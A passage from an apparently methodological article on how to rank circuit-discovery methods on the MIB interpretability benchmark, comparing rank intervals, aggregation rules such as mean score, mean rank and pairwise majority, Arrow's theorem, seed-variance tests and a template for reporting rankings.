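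Some rankings still look fairly certain under this approach. When Mogstad and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, the countries with the best and worst school test results stayed much the same. Their ranking of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility was also fairly precise, but it became much less informative when they included every zone.

Test-based intervals also handle ties better. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which some models were tied. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests.

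Neuhof and Benjamini also predict the rank a model will have on a new task, which is what most leaderboard users want to know. They compute a rank interval on each existing task, then combine the intervals into one that covers the new task's rank with a guaranteed probability. With T existing tasks, the error rate they allow for the choice of tasks has to be at least 2/(T + 1). For four tasks that is 40%, so the guarantee can't exceed 60% even if the scores within each task are exact. A 95% guarantee would take at least 39 tasks.

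With four tasks, the prediction interval runs from a method's best rank to its worst. If we ignore noise within tasks, the interval is 1 to 3 for each of the three leading methods and exactly 4 for NAP-IG. MIB therefore gives some evidence about which methods belong in the leading group on a new task, but none about their order. Even this assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the original four.

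### Mean score, mean rank and pairwise majority

The overall order also depends on how a leaderboard combines its tasks. Three common rules give three different results for the same CMD scores, even with every task weighted equally:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean score | EAP-IG-inputs 0.060, EAP 0.066, EAP-IG-activations 0.085 |
| Mean rank | EAP-IG-activations 1.88, EAP 2.00, EAP-IG-inputs 2.13 |
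| Pairwise majority | EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs on two tasks, loses on one and ties on one; EAP splits the tasks 2 to 2 with each of them |

Mean score and mean rank produce exactly opposite orders. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs by 0.005 on IOI and 0.010 on MCQA but loses by 0.113 on ARC. Mean rank counts each of these differences as one place, while in the mean score the loss on ARC outweighs both wins.

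Mean score makes sense if a gap of 0.1 means the same on every task. If it doesn't, the result depends on an arbitrary scale. Were the ARC scores a tenth as large, EAP-IG-activations would have the best mean, even though no method would have changed places on any task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested language-model benchmarks with a similar change. Replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones shrinks the gaps between models, and should leave their order on that task alone. In the worst cases they found, this reversed 54% of the pairs in the overall ranking on OpenLLM, whose tasks disagree strongly, and 11% on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike. (They rescale τ so that 0 means identical orders, and their diversity score is 1 − W, so their figures run in the opposite direction from the ones above.)

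Mean rank has the weakness that Benavoli and colleagues found in the Nemenyi test, where adding a third method can change how two others compare. MIB has an example. EAP with mean ablation has a worse CMD than ordinary EAP in all eleven cells. Adding it to the comparison nevertheless moves ordinary EAP from second to first:

| Method | Rank sum before | Rank sum after |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 8 | 8 |
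| EAP-IG-inputs | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| EAP, mean ablation | – | 15 |

The added method scores 0.233 on ARC, where lower is better, and pushes EAP-IG-activations, at 0.237, down one place. Rounding could explain a gap that small, but the weakness is general. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length. In 44 of 57 school and university subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

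Pairwise majority avoids this because it compares two methods using only their own results. But it may not produce an order. In an example that Zhang and Hardt use to criticise rank-based scores, four tasks rank three methods A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so every method loses to another. Gordienko and colleagues searched for combinations of models and metrics that produce such cycles, and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

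No rule can avoid all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no way of combining rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a complete and consistent order, whatever the separate rankings are
- put A above B when every ranking does
- decide between A and B without considering where the rankings place anyone else
- keep any single ranking from always deciding the result

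Mean rank violates the third condition, and pairwise majority violates the first. The theorem doesn't cover mean score because mean score uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which also makes it depend on the scale.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that the theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, while real benchmarks often have more structure. With an odd number of tasks and no ties, majority voting can't produce a cycle if the methods can be placed on a line so that, for each task, the methods on either side of the best one rank lower the further they are from it. With three methods, this requires one that never comes last. The three methods don't meet this condition on MIB, because EAP comes last on IOI, EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA and EAP-IG-activations on ARC.

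When the structure is missing, they advise first checking whether the majority results still form an order. If the results don't, the next step is to look for a method that beats every other, and if there is none, to report the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. They designed this procedure for combining metrics, but it also works for tasks. On MIB's CMD scores, it gives a shortlist of EAP and the two EAP-IG variants, ahead of NAP-IG, information flow routes and the random baseline. The rank intervals give the same leading group.

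Pairwise results are the safest way to support a claim that one method beats another. A leaderboard also needs a way to sort its rows. Mean score is reasonable for CMD because the score for a perfect result is about the same on every task, and so is the score for a random one. Mean score is harder to defend for CPR, where scores on IOI are much more spread out and therefore have more influence on the mean. If mean score and mean rank produce different winners, the leaderboard should include a note that they differ.

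### Proposals from circuit research

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a circuit's stability by rerunning the method that found it on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, then reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but say the field needs to discuss where to set the threshold.

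In their own bootstrap results, only one of eight combinations of task and model meets the standard, and its circuits have a single edge. A standard that nearly every useful circuit fails may still be right for someone who wants to claim that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism.

The stability of a method's circuits across resamples is the wrong test for a ranking of methods. In the Pythia models, ACDC had a large lead even though its circuits were unstable. Researchers can use the same 100 resamples to measure how stable the ranking is by running both methods on each resample and recording the difference in score. With 100 resamples, the share on which one method beats the other has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 90% but not from 65%.

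A second proposal comes from Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance*, part of an online framework for evaluating circuits. It repeats an evaluation with 20 seeds for the choice of prompts, and advises treating the difference between two circuits as "not meaningful" if its sign changes with any seed. Researchers could apply the same test to methods without changing it, and it measures the right thing because it uses paired differences.

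Requiring the difference between two methods to have the same sign on every seed is too strict. Suppose method A's true lead equals the standard deviation of the difference between seeds. A then wins on about 84% of seeds, and its chance of winning on all 20 is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. Yet its average lead over 20 seeds would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence that A is better on average. Even a lead twice as large would fail the test 37% of the time. The rule also becomes harder to pass as researchers add seeds, so it penalises more careful work. Reporting the share of seeds that A wins, with an interval for the average difference, still shows how consistent the ranking is and avoids these problems.

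The same guidance treats results from one seed as trustworthy if the standard deviation is below 2% of the mean score. For a mean score of 0.80, the standard deviation must be below 0.016. Leaderboard gaps are often smaller than that, so meeting this threshold isn't enough to rank methods with close scores.

### One headline score or a table

Many users want a single score, for good reason. Existing per-task results don't cover a new task, so an average may be the best guide available. A single score is also harder to cherry-pick than per-task results. If three methods are equally good, each has an 80% chance of coming first on at least one of four independent tasks, and its developers could then advertise that task.

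But an average doesn't show how methods compare on each task. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs has the best average performance, which is true of their CMD scores. However, EAP-IG-activations is slightly better on IOI, and on ARC it is nearly twice as far from the full model as EAP-IG-inputs. A researcher who studies how models copy names should probably try EAP-IG-activations, and one who studies science questions should avoid it.

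A headline score is safe when the results on individual tasks support the ranking it gives. Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR in every MIB cell, so any sensible average puts it first. For CMD, the tier would be a better headline, with the mean scores beside it and the table of tasks directly below. This adds a few columns but lets readers weight the tasks to suit their own work.

Gordienko and colleagues show why a report should state separately how stable the winner is and how stable the full order is. When they resampled the questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 75.6%.

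### A template

The template below uses the CMD comparison as an example. The intervals treat the four tasks as a random sample, and widening them to allow for three comparisons would not change the conclusion.

| Item | CMD on MIB, three leading methods |
|---|---|
| Tasks | IOI, arithmetic, MCQA and ARC, weighted equally, with ARC Easy and Challenge combined; one to four models per task |
| Corruption rules | One fixed rule per task, such as ABC for IOI |
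| Seeds | No spread over prompt draws available; only the random baseline is an average over three seeds |
| Missing cells | None of the 11; arithmetic and ARC Challenge have results only for Llama |
| Paired differences, with 95% intervals (negative favours the first method) | EAP-IG-inputs minus EAP: −0.005 (−0.044 to 0.033)<br>EAP-IG-activations minus EAP-IG-inputs: 0.025 (−0.070 to 0.119)<br>EAP-IG-activations minus EAP: 0.019 (−0.098 to 0.137) |
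| Order with one task left out | EAP leads without IOI, EAP-IG-activations leads without ARC, and EAP-IG-inputs leads without arithmetic or MCQA |
| Scope of the claim | On these four tasks, with these models and corruption rules, all three methods have a better average CMD than NAP-IG and information flow routes; their order among themselves is unresolved |
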